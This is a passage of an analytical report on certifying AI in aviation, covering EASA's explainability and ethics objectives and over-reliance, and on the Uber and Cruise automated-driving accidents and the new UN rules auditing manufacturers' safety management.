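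There are good reasons to keep some of these questions out of certification. An aviation authority has no obvious reason to set wages, and a controller's opinion of a new tool may reflect a pay dispute more than a hazard. But staffing affects safety. If an airport removes a controller's assistant because ISA has reduced the workload, fewer people remain to take over when ISA fails. EASA's eight provisions for organisations do not mention staffing levels, so Kirwan's question addresses a gap in them.

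Three HAIKU teams worked through the requirements, usually in a one-day meeting. One team was developing FOCUS, which detects when a pilot flying alone has been startled, for instance by a lightning strike, and highlights the instrument that needs attention. That team's meeting produced 27 points to consider. The team then added spoken prompts and looked at how to show whether FOCUS was on, how to measure workload and whether FOCUS might interfere with other alerts.

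Another team was building COMBI, which finds alternative airports in less than a minute when bad weather closes the planned one. A crew takes 12 to 15 minutes. The questions mainly helped this team clarify the roles of pilots and the AI, and how pilots would understand the AI's choices. ISA's team used them to refine how controllers interact with the tool and how they would handle its errors. In a later check against 95 requirements from an expanded set, ISA's developers agreed that ISA could show how uncertain its advice was.

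Kirwan reports that all three teams found the exercise useful. No comparison shows whether it made their designs safer, and some of the answers are generous. One question is whether users trust the AI without trusting it too much, and whether they learn to recognise its mistakes. The recorded answer is "yes", although according to the accompanying note, nobody had taught users to recognise mistakes, and pilots and controllers did not over-trust the systems because they knew these were prototypes. The trials therefore give a certifier little evidence about whether users would over-trust a finished product that had worked well for two years.

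The questions on organisational readiness were hardly tested. Kirwan considers them more suitable for later stages of development, and the teams could not answer many of them yet. ISA's developers skipped both this area and training in their check, which is reasonable for a research prototype with no employer, roster or pay scale. These questions go furthest beyond a regulator's, but they have the least evidence behind them, and a company preparing for real service would be the first to find out whether they work.

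## How explanations for pilots and controllers bear on safety and ethics

The controllers who tried ISA found its explanations clear but wanted some of them earlier. They were judging the explanations as users managing aircraft, and helping users act safely in the moment is only one of three purposes an explanation can serve. It can also help engineers and investigators find out what went wrong, or give people reasons they are owed, for instance because a decision has damaged their career.

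### One warning and three purposes

An AI adviser that tells pilots when to break off a landing might display "Go around: 20 knots too fast". The pilots confirm this on the airspeed indicator and climb away. The explanation is useful to them because it is short, timely and easy to check at a glance.

The engineers who later examine the flight want to know why the warning came four seconds later than it did in tests. To find out, they need the sensor readings, the exact version of the model and some way of seeing which inputs affected its output, because the message on the display does not help them. A pilot at 300 feet could not use a full record of these.

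Suppose the airline sends the captain for retraining based on the adviser's log. The captain can fairly ask what standard the airline applied, whether anyone considered that a controller had asked the crew to keep their speed up, and how to contest the decision. Neither the message nor the engineers' data contains the answers.

EASA has names for the first two purposes. *Operational explainability* gives end users information about how the system reached its result, in a form and at a time they can use. *Development and post-operations explainability* is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper keeps this division. The third purpose has no category of its own, though parts of it appear among the ethics objectives.

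The omission matters most for systems that operate without human supervision. EASA sees no need for operational explanations at Level 3B because there is no end user, though explanations for engineers apply at every level. But passengers and other pilots affected by such a system's decision may still be owed an explanation.

### Five attributes of a useful explanation

The Concept Paper has 19 explainability objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-19. In those on operational explainability, EASA first asks the applicant to decide what explanation the user needs for each output that matters to the user's task. EASA then proposes five attributes that a certifier could assess.

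| Attribute | What the applicant should ensure | In the go-around adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability (EXP-11) | The explanation is clear and unambiguous | "Too fast" instead of "stability index 0.71" |
| Relevance (EXP-12) | The user can judge from it whether the output is appropriate | It names the airspeed, which the pilots can check |
| Level of abstraction (EXP-13 and EXP-14) | The amount of detail suits the task, the situation and the user | A few words in the air and a fuller account after landing |
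| Timeliness (EXP-15 and EXP-16) | It comes when the user needs it, with more on request | It appears while there is still room to climb away |
| Validity (EXP-17) | The explanation is valid for each output that matters | The speed really did trigger the warning |

EASA lists what a relevant explanation might contain, such as the system's goal, the factors it weighed, any trade-off between cost and risk, and the source of its data. The source can matter a great deal in a cockpit with two pilots, because if one is reading the adviser's weather data and the other is looking at the radar, they may disagree without knowing why.

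Timeliness starts in training, where pilots learn how a system works so that they can interpret its behaviour later. EASA calls this "latent" explainability. In flight, the system should inform the crew before it does anything that affects how the aircraft flies, such as lowering the landing gear. In an emergency, there may be no benefit in explaining anything until afterwards. The ISA controllers' complaint was about timeliness. A certifier would have to determine the right moment by trial, because it depends on how long a person needs to read the reason and still act on it.

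EASA's advice on the level of abstraction has a flaw. It suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while distrustful users may want more. This is probably true, but users who trust the system too much are the ones who most need a reason to check it. If they can reduce explanations to a minimum, as EXP-14 might allow, the setting would remove information from the people least likely to notice a mistake.

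Validity gets the least attention of the five. EXP-17 is a single sentence with no suggested means of compliance, although an invalid explanation may be worse than none. Engineers often produce explanations with a second program that approximates the network's behaviour near one input, or with a saliency map, which is meant to highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. Either can look convincing but be wrong about what the network did.

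A certifier could ask for a test of the reasons the adviser gives for its warnings. If the stated reason is excessive speed, engineers can replay the approach with only the speed corrected. If the warning still appears, speed was not the reason, or at least not the only one. Repeating this over a few thousand recorded approaches would show how often the stated reason makes a difference. The test needs no pilots, so it would cost little compared with simulator trials.

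### Confidence levels and recordings

An explanation can also include a measure of how far to rely on the output. EXP-04 requires the system to be able to indicate its level of confidence, and EXP-05 to EXP-07 require it to monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within their specified limits. EASA also wants users trained in what to do when this monitoring raises a warning, which is sensible because a low-confidence warning is not much help to a pilot who has no procedure for responding to it.

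A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of all the outputs marked 99 per cent, about 99 in 100 should be correct. But this can be true on average and false when it matters. Take 10,000 outputs marked 99 per cent, of which 9,900 come from ordinary weather and 100 from fog. If the system is right 99.5 per cent of the time in ordinary weather and half the time in fog, its overall accuracy is

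(9,900 × 0.995 + 100 × 0.5) ÷ 10,000 = 99 per cent.

The figure on the display is correct overall, but in fog it is no more useful to a pilot than chance. An authority should therefore ask for calibration results for each important condition as well as for the whole test set.

EXP-09 requires a means of recording the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interaction with the user. EASA distinguishes three uses for the recordings. The airline or air traffic provider checks that its staff are using the system safely, the manufacturer checks that the system still performs as designed, and official investigators reconstruct accidents. Recording should start automatically, and on an aircraft the data for investigators must be stored in memory that can survive a crash.

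Recorded inputs are especially valuable when a model no longer learns in service, because engineers can feed them to an identical copy, reproduce the output and then vary one input at a time. They cannot do this with a pilot's memory of the event. The recording is less informative about the users. It may show that a controller accepted a bad suggestion but not whether the controller had read it. EASA therefore suggests that investigators may also need voice communications or even images of what users do at their workstations.

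The second purpose of explanation conflicts with privacy here. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that companies should use pilots' data only with the pilots' specific collective consent, under an agreement that pays them for the data's commercial value. The payment has little to do with safety, but asking for consent may make pilots less likely to resist recording. Official investigations exist to prevent accidents and do not assign blame, but a recording made for one could still reach a court or an employer unless somebody has the authority to prevent it.

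### Do explanations help people catch wrong advice?

EASA cautions against assuming that explanations make people trust a system. Trust also depends on a user's training, past experience and how predictable the system is, and an explanation that reports a malfunction will not, and should not, raise it. Greater trust does not always make a system safer, because people may over-trust or under-trust its outputs, as EASA warns in its September 2026 paper. A good explanation therefore has to raise trust when the system is right and lower it when the system is wrong.

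An overall score can hide a failure to do the second. In this invented example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 950 right and 50 wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that users accept | 855 of 950 | 931 of 950 |
| Wrong recommendations that users reject | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Correct responses in total | 88.5 per cent | 95.1 per cent |
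| Wrong recommendations that users accept | 20 | 30 |

With explanations, users perform much better overall, but they also accept 50% more wrong recommendations. That trade-off would be excellent for film recommendations, but in a control tower, accepting ten more wrong recommendations might matter far more than no longer rejecting 76 good ones.

Experiments outside aviation have found something similar. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People did better with the AI than without it, but explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

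*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and neither explanations nor confidence levels reliably changed this. The combination brought gains where people alone were better than the AI. One likely reason is that they could tell when to overrule it, which would be an argument for maintaining controllers' skills.

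Some evidence points the other way. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 731 people in five experiments to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. When a maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. They made less use of explanations that took effort to follow.

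These findings do not transfer directly to aviation, because controllers have years of training and are responsible for passengers' lives, while volunteers solving a maze have little to lose. AI systems have also improved a great deal since these experiments. Still, the maze results suggest a reasonable design rule, that an explanation should point to something the user can verify faster than they could redo the whole task. For example, a user can check "20 knots too fast" more quickly than a list of 40 weighted factors, even if the list is complete.

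The ISA trial cannot settle the question for controllers, because it included no deliberately wrong advice. A proper test would give explanations to half the controllers, plant one convincing error for each controller, and count how many in each group accept it. If explanations halved the proportion who accept the error from 40 to 20 per cent, the test would need about 160 controllers to have an 80 per cent chance of showing it, twenty times as many as took part in the ISA trial. A manufacturer working with several air traffic providers could run a study of that size, but a single research project could hardly do so.

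### Eight ethics objectives

If explanations can increase acceptance of wrong advice, over-reliance is a safety problem. EASA nevertheless put over-reliance under ethics in Issue 2. Its ethics objectives come from the work of an expert group set up by the European Commission. The group published guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019 and a list of questions for assessing it in 2020. EASA adapted the questions to aviation and added eight objectives of its own.

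| Objective | What the applicant must do | Relation to safety |
|---|---|---|
| ET-01 | Carry out an ethics assessment of any system that uses machine learning | Covers all the others |
| ET-02 | Ensure there is no risk of over-reliance, emotional attachment, addictive behaviour or manipulation | Direct for over-reliance |
| ET-03 | Comply with data protection law | Separate |
| ET-04 | Avoid unfair bias that could harm performance and safety | Direct, by its own wording |
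| ET-05 | Tell end users that they are dealing with AI and whether it records their personal data | Partly direct |
| ET-06 | Analyse and reduce harm to the environment and human health | Mostly separate |
| ET-07 | Identify the new skills users need and close gaps in training | Direct |
| ET-08 | Assess the risk of deskilling and reduce it by training | Direct |

ET-07 and ET-08 would also suit a safety assessment because, apart from any ethical concern about the dignity of skilled work, a controller who can no longer sequence aircraft unaided is a poor backup for a tool that fails. For ET-08, EASA expects an analysis of the skills that users need to keep, practice in a controlled environment and an evaluation at the end of the training, with stricter measures for Level 2B than for 2A. Because the evaluation measures skill just after practice, it would reveal less about deskilling than a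 surprise test some months later.

ET-04 covers unfair bias only so far as it affects performance and safety. A speech recogniser that misunderstands controllers with a regional accent would clearly come under it. A rostering program that gives one group of pilots all the early starts might be just as unfair but fall outside it, unless the pilots became too tired to fly safely. Waller's slides, *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, summarise newer wording for the rulemaking that omits this safety condition. If the final text also omits it, an aviation authority will have to judge fairness even where bias does not affect safety.

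An AI system could leak a pilot's medical data or use a great deal of electricity without making a flight any more dangerous, so privacy and environmental impact need to be considered separately from safety. Under ET-06, the applicant should also consider rebound effects. For example, a landing tool might be so efficient that the airport adds flights, which would expose its neighbours to more noise. EASA asks for less on privacy. A record or a data protection impact assessment can serve as evidence that the applicant took a compliant approach, and EASA leaves questions of data protection law to the data protection authorities.

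ET-05 belongs partly to each group. Telling a pilot that a message comes from a learned model may improve safety, because the pilot can watch for the mistakes such models make. Telling the same pilot that the system records personal data respects a right. Among the eight objectives, this notice is the closest to giving people reasons they are owed, although saying that a recording exists does not explain a decision based on it.

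### Can a company show that there is no risk of over-reliance?

ET-02 is impossible to meet if read literally, because EASA regards even systems with the *potential* to create over-reliance as unacceptable in aviation. People can come to rely too much on any tool that is usually right, including the autopilots that airlines have used for decades, so the only sure way to remove that potential is to make a system too poor for anyone to rely on.

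Testing cannot prove that a system is free of risk, because even an unbroken run of successes only puts an upper limit on its error rate.

Under EASA's definition, reliance on a system becomes over-reliance when the user can no longer oversee it. Applicants should therefore test whether users can oversee the system, which a simulator trial can show. This is only a partial solution, because the trial doesn't show whether users will still oversee the system on a quiet shift when nobody is watching them.

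A requirement that a company could meet would limit over-reliance, measured as the extra errors people make with the tool compared with working unaided. If controllers working unaided notice a dangerously small gap between aircraft 95 per cent of the time, and controllers whose tool has just recommended that gap notice it 80 per cent of the time, the tool has lowered their detection rate by 15 percentage points. An authority could decide how large a difference it will accept for a function of a given severity.

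The limit should also allow for some failures, or companies will be tempted to plant easy errors. To support a miss rate below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a company would need

- 59 users if none of them misses the error,
- 93 users if one does, and
- 124 users if two do.

The users should have worked with the tool for months before the test, since over-reliance takes time to develop. This is the most awkward part to arrange, because controllers can hardly use an unapproved tool for months in a working tower. The company could run it in shadow mode, where controllers see its suggestions but do not act on them, or the authority could first approve it for quiet periods and repeat the test before extending its use. Shadow mode is safer but probably produces less reliance than live use.

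EASA is moving over-reliance to the human factors objectives, but the newer wording that Waller summarises still requires Level 2 systems to carry "no risk" of attachment, addictive behaviour or manipulation. The absolute language does less harm for these risks because a designer can leave out features such as a flattering voice or a reward for frequent use, and an inspector can check for them. Over-reliance, however, may develop just because the product is good.

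### What aviation professionals think

EASA also asked aviation professionals with some connection to AI how they felt about it. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports the answers of 231 respondents to the survey, which ran for three weeks and closed in January 2024. About four in five were men, a similar proportion had more than ten years' experience, and three-quarters worked directly with AI systems.

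The survey's respondents rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7 for each of eight imaginary situations, and had to explain any acceptance rating of 3 or below. The overall average was 4.4, just above the midpoint of 4. Trust averaged 4.28, a little lower than acceptance (4.34) and comfort (4.58).

| Situation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Software allocates airport terminals to airlines | 4.88 |
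| A controller works in a team with AI | 4.71 |
| Software assigns crew to flights using personal data | 4.56 |
| AI starts a go-around by itself | 4.46 |
| AI transcribes voice communications | 4.43 |
| AI assists with maintenance decisions | 4.36 |
| AI monitors a pilot's physiological data | 4.18 |
| AI takes over a controller's role, with a risk of deskilling | Lowest of the eight (3.62 for comfort) |

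Respondents were most at ease with the terminal allocation, which had little bearing on safety or their own performance. They found deskilling the worst situation ethically, and it was also one of the more dangerous. They were convinced that controllers who had stopped practising could not recover manually if the technology failed.

Of the 231 respondents, 171 (74 per cent) rejected at least one of the eight situations, although the report's summary gives the figure as two-thirds. This figure can be high even if few people object to each situation, because each respondent had eight chances to object. If respondents rejected each situation 15 per cent of the time, independently of their other answers, nearly three-quarters of them would reject at least one.

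Berlenga sorted the objections into 2,395 items. About 30 per cent concerned the AI system itself, 28 per cent its effects on people, 11 per cent the use of data and 6 per cent threats to aviation safety. Safety concerns made up more than 6 per cent of the items, because the first group includes poor performance and badly defined operating conditions, which are also safety problems.

Respondents were much firmer on regulation. In the six situations where they were asked about it, the share in favour ranged from 80.5 per cent for terminal allocation to 98.3 per cent for teamwork with AI, according to Waller. They most often named EASA as the right body to oversee the rules, which is not very surprising, since EASA ran the survey and sent it to its own AI community. We can also infer little from this sample about line pilots and controllers who have never worked with AI, and nothing about passengers.

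When asked who should be accountable when a person works with AI, respondents most often chose the organisation that deploys the system (39 per cent), and only 6 per cent chose the end user. This conflicts with EASA's position that the user of a Level 2 system remains accountable for the operation. Both could be right if the user is accountable for handling the system as trained, and the organisation for the training and for choosing the system. But the objectives do not specify how accountability is divided, which a controller facing an inquiry would want to know.

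### Does ethics belong in a safety approval?

Critics of the ethics assessment can question whether an aviation authority is competent to judge it. The authority's staff understand flight controls and perhaps pilots' workload, but they have no special ability to judge fairness or the future of work. EASA concedes part of this by leaving the answers on work, skills and society to other authorities and treating parts of accountability as outside its remit. A company may then spend months on an assessment that nobody at the agency is able to evaluate.

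Mixing ethics objectives with safety requirements can also weaken the safety requirements. Applicants faced with an objective that nobody can meet, such as ET-02, learn to answer with reassuring prose, and they may start doing the same for objectives where evidence exists. If a warning system would prevent accidents, delaying it over its electricity consumption could also lead to deaths. The FAA's roadmap has no compulsory ethics assessment, and an American manufacturer might reasonably ask what safety benefit the European one brings.

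In *Flying High for AI?* (2021), Emanuilov and Dheu, two legal researchers at the University of Leuven, criticise policy built on ill-defined notions such as trustworthiness. They argue that trustworthiness belongs to the institutions that approve AI and manage its risks, not to the technology. They point to the damage that the 737 MAX did to confidence in the FAA. On this view, a long ethics file about a machine is a distraction if the public mainly wants to know whether the authority examined the machine independently.

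The case for including ethics is partly practical. Aviation authorities already regulate noise and emissions, so their approvals cover more than safety. Approval is also when an authority has most influence over a design. For example, it is far easier to decide what a cockpit camera records before the manufacturer builds it than after an airline has installed it in 200 aircraft. Safety also depends on cooperation from people who feel fairly treated, as the pilots' demands about their data show.

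Each side is right about different objectives. Over-reliance, deskilling, missing skills and dangerous bias should be treated as safety issues, with measured limits that can stop an approval if exceeded, because calling them ethics makes them sound optional. Privacy and environmental harm also need scrutiny, but from authorities that know the subject. A company could submit those authorities' decisions with its application so that EASA doesn't have to repeat the work. EASA would still have to settle conflicts between objectives, such as how much of a controller's working day a recorder may capture for a future investigation.

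The newer proposals only partly follow this division because, as worded in Waller's slides, they also require that a Level 2 system and its intended use have no "socially unacceptable characteristics". A manufacturer could test a prototype with several hundred controllers and still not know whether the prototype met that condition, or whose opinion would decide.

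## Automated driving accidents and the auditing of safety management

Cars need fewer separate approvals than aircraft before they reach the public, and in 2018 a company could test a self-driving prototype in Arizona without showing the state how it would keep people safe. Accidents involving Uber in 2018 and the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023 exposed failures in the companies as well as in their software. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules that require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management before an automated car can be approved.

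### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software processed data from the car's cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

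| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so steer around it |
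| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, but braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and a gentle slowdown is planned |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using the record of her earlier positions. It therefore kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as an object that had just appeared. Uber had also not programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, although the company's test operators often encountered them.

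Uber had suppressed emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to act, but it did not alert the operator. It then braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently.

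When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Stopping in that distance would have taken a deceleration of

19.3² ÷ (2 × 22) = 8.5 metres per second squared.

That is above Uber's limit but slightly below the roughly 9 that police found the car could achieve on that road, so immediate full braking might just have stopped it in time. Removing only the one-second wait would have helped much less, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Under that limit, the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. By this point the software could do little to prevent the collision, and her safety depended on other protections.

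One of these was Volvo's emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off whenever its software was controlling the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors. However, a British research centre re-enacted the accident on a test track and also found that the system either avoided the dummy or slowed the car considerably. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the accident, it had changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

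### The operator and the company behind her

The other protection was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television programme throughout the drive. She looked down 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

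It also blamed Uber for failing to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that rarely fails. This explanation does not fit perfectly, because according to press reports Uber's cars needed human intervention every few miles, which should have kept operators alert, and watching television is a more deliberate choice than letting attention drift. But the operator had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode and had not needed to intervene for the last 19 minutes. Whether or not complacency explains her inattention, Uber needed to check whether its operators were watching the road.

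It could have done so, because a camera in each car filmed the operator. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators using phones and dismissed nine of them, but investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings. Ten still frames chosen at random from a drive like her last one would have had a 98 per cent chance of showing her looking down at least once.

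In autumn 2017 Uber had also removed the second employee from each car, who sat in the passenger seat and took notes on the system's behaviour. Uber said a new tablet made note-taking easy enough for one person, and the change let the company put more cars on the road. But a second employee could also watch the road, and would probably have objected to the television programme.

Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The NTSB attributed the division's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to address their complacency to an inadequate safety culture.

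Most of the evidence for that judgement is missing procedures, which an inspector can check. The NTSB inferred the values and habits from their absence. The inference is plausible for Uber, which also failed to do the drug tests that its own policy required. A later section examines whether measures of safety culture predict safety.

### Pressure inside Uber and little oversight outside

Arizona had invited companies to test there and required almost nothing of them. If a person was in the car, the company did not have to submit an application or a safety plan. Federal oversight relied on voluntary safety assessments. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator, invited developers to assess their own safety and publish the results, but did not evaluate them. Sixteen developers had done so by the time of the NTSB's report, while 62 had permits to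 test in California. The NTSB called for compulsory assessments that NHTSA would evaluate, and for states to have experts review a company's safety plan before allowing tests.

In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, the safety researcher Carl Macrae (2022) looked more closely at the company, analysing 48 investigation documents, company reviews and press reports on the accident. He sorted the sources of risk into five kinds: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or failed to learn) and cultural.

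His organisational category has five patterns. Operators received no warning while the software suppressed braking. Uber had no safety management system and no specialists to run one. It had also halved the number of people in each car, which weakened supervision. Regulators set no performance standards.

Macrae adds to the NTSB's account mainly by explaining why the company made these choices. Managers reportedly focused on the number of miles driven, which is a poor measure of how well a car drives and rises faster with one operator per car than with two. The chief executive had said in 2016 that Uber might not survive unless it was among the first to sell self-driving rides. In November 2017 managers reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later engineers disabled emergency braking. Staff who worried about safety had no authority to stop the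 tests.

Some of this comes from journalists' unnamed sources, and Macrae describes his framework as provisional because it is based on one accident. Many start-ups have ambitious deadlines and misleading targets without having a fatal accident, so no one could have predicted the crash from these patterns. They are useful because they show how one commercial aim can weaken several protections at once. The second employee and the emergency braking looked like independent safeguards, but the company reduced both while trying to drive more miles more smoothly.

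### The Cruise accident and what regulators were told

California reviewed companies before granting them permits, but this did not prevent an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM).

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent's report found that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident and had slowed only marginally before the impact. The clearer failure came afterwards, when the software wrongly labelled the event a side collision and began to pull over with the woman still under the car (Fortune, 2024). The car dragged her about six metres, and she survived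 with serious injuries.

Pulling over after a minor side collision is reasonable, because a stationary car blocks traffic and may cause another crash. But moving could crush someone under the car, which is far worse than an unnecessary delay, so the software should have required strong evidence that nobody was there before moving. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Exponent found technical errors led the car to continue when it should have made an emergency stop.

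In meetings with the authorities after the accident, Cruise staff played or tried to play a video that included the dragging. Transmission problems interrupted or blocked it, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one of the department's reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging when they met on the morning after the accident.

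For the 22 days before the suspension, Cruise's other cars could carry passengers despite a fault that the department did not fully understand. Poor reporting can itself be a hazard, because an authority cannot restrict a system on evidence it does not have.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated this conduct for Cruise and GM and found no proof that employees had intended to mislead anyone. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the firm blamed poor leadership, uncoordinated internal processes, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the inquiry documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's, although GM was also the firm's client.

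The authorities judged Cruise more harshly than Quinn Emanuel did. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA 1.5 million dollars over crash reports that had left out the dragging. Two months later it admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a fine of 500,000 dollars. Quinn Emanuel may still be right that no senior manager planned a deception, but the admission means the video connection cannot explain everything. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

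### Rules that examine the manufacturer

Car regulators distinguish between driver assistance, where the person remains responsible for driving, and automated driving, where the system performs the whole task. UN rules now cover both.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers assistance systems that steer and control speed together. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, give increasingly urgent warnings if not, and stop if the driver still doesn't respond. The manufacturer must not mislead drivers about what the system can do, and must monitor its safety in use. This monitoring of the driver would probably have caught someone who looked down as often as the operator in Tempe. It is less effective with a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else, because a camera can measure where the eyes point but not what the driver has understood.

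The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules took about ten years to write. They consist of UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a parallel global technical regulation that countries with other systems can also use.

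UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements of the rules. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the manufacturer must show that it poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system covering the product's whole life. It must also show that its simulations are credible, record safety data in the vehicle, and keep monitoring and reporting performance after sale.

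GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with fixed pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For instance, a manufacturer might claim that its car never moves off with a person underneath. It would support this with a description of the sensors that check for a person, results from simulations and track tests, and an analysis of what happens if a sensor is dirty. Under the safety management system, a named person keeps the argument up to date, and monitoring in service shows whether it still holds.

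There is a good reason to prefer this to a single test. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles. By the rule used in earlier sections, showing that a car does no worse would take about

3 ÷ (1.2 × 10⁻⁸) = 250 million miles

without a death. A large fleet can accumulate that distance in service, but hardly before approval, and a software update may make the old miles less relevant. A fixed set of test scenarios would be cheaper, but developers would learn to pass it. The weakness of the safety case is that the company writes it. As with Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the authority has to know enough to find what the argument leaves out.

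UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption. For the UN regulation this looks too early, because the underlying treaty gives countries six months to object after the UN notifies them, which points to around January 2027. The UN (2026) notice to the treaty's members explains that a regulation takes effect on the date in its text, except in countries that have objected or do not intend to apply it from then. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. (The FIA is the international federation of motoring organisations.)

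### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but the government did not expect the full approval scheme to be running until the second half of 2027. The act requires self-driving vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must be responsible for how each vehicle drives, and the approving authority must be satisfied with that company's reputation, finances and competence. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. Vehicles with nobody in charge on board need a licensed operator.

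The act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from the authority or give it false information, with heavier penalties if somebody is killed or seriously injured as a result. A named manager can also be liable. The threat of prosecution addresses the Cruise case more directly than an audit does, because it gives managers a personal reason to follow the company's reporting procedure, while an audit checks whether the company has one.

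In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve a model before sale, though it can investigate defects and have vehicles recalled. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. States decide who may operate on their roads, so a company can face a much more detailed review in one state than in another.

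Self-certification is defensible because it lets a manufacturer introduce an improvement without waiting for an official, and manufacturers that certify carelessly face lawsuits and recalls. NHTSA would need far more specialists to examine every system in advance, and the FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that an understaffed authority may approve systems it has not understood. Self-certification works best where the standards are precise, such as how strong a seat belt must be.

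Self-certification works poorly for automated driving because the federal standards do not test how well software drives. The NTSB noted that Uber did not violate any of these standards by converting the Volvo it was testing in Tempe and switching off the car's emergency braking. Uber could therefore have truthfully certified the car. Boeing's engineers, by contrast, made their findings on the FAA's behalf and against rules that covered flight controls.

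The American position may move closer to the UN's. At a January 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the US representative praised the draft global regulation and said the US would publish it for public comment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, stresses that the draft uses a safety case instead of one numerical threshold. But a global technical regulation does not apply on American roads until the government turns it into domestic law, and a comment period is only an early step.

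### What would an audit have found?

An auditor at Uber would have found the largest problem within a day, because there was no safety management system to audit. Even if the company had hurriedly written one, an auditor could have learned a lot by asking for the risk assessment that justified removing the second employee and for the results of random checks on operators. Uber could not state how often it made those checks. A competent auditor would have refused to accept a human as the main safeguard without evidence that the person was watching.

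The same auditor might easily have missed the software fault. An audit establishes that a company has a process for finding hazards, and perhaps follows a few hazards through it. The loss of tracking history was a detail of one component, and to find it someone would have had to ask what happens when a pedestrian's classification changes repeatedly. That question belongs in the safety case, or in a structured hazard study like the one on the air traffic assistant. Uber's operators regularly encountered people crossing the road and could have prompted the question, but communication between them and the company's engineers was poor.

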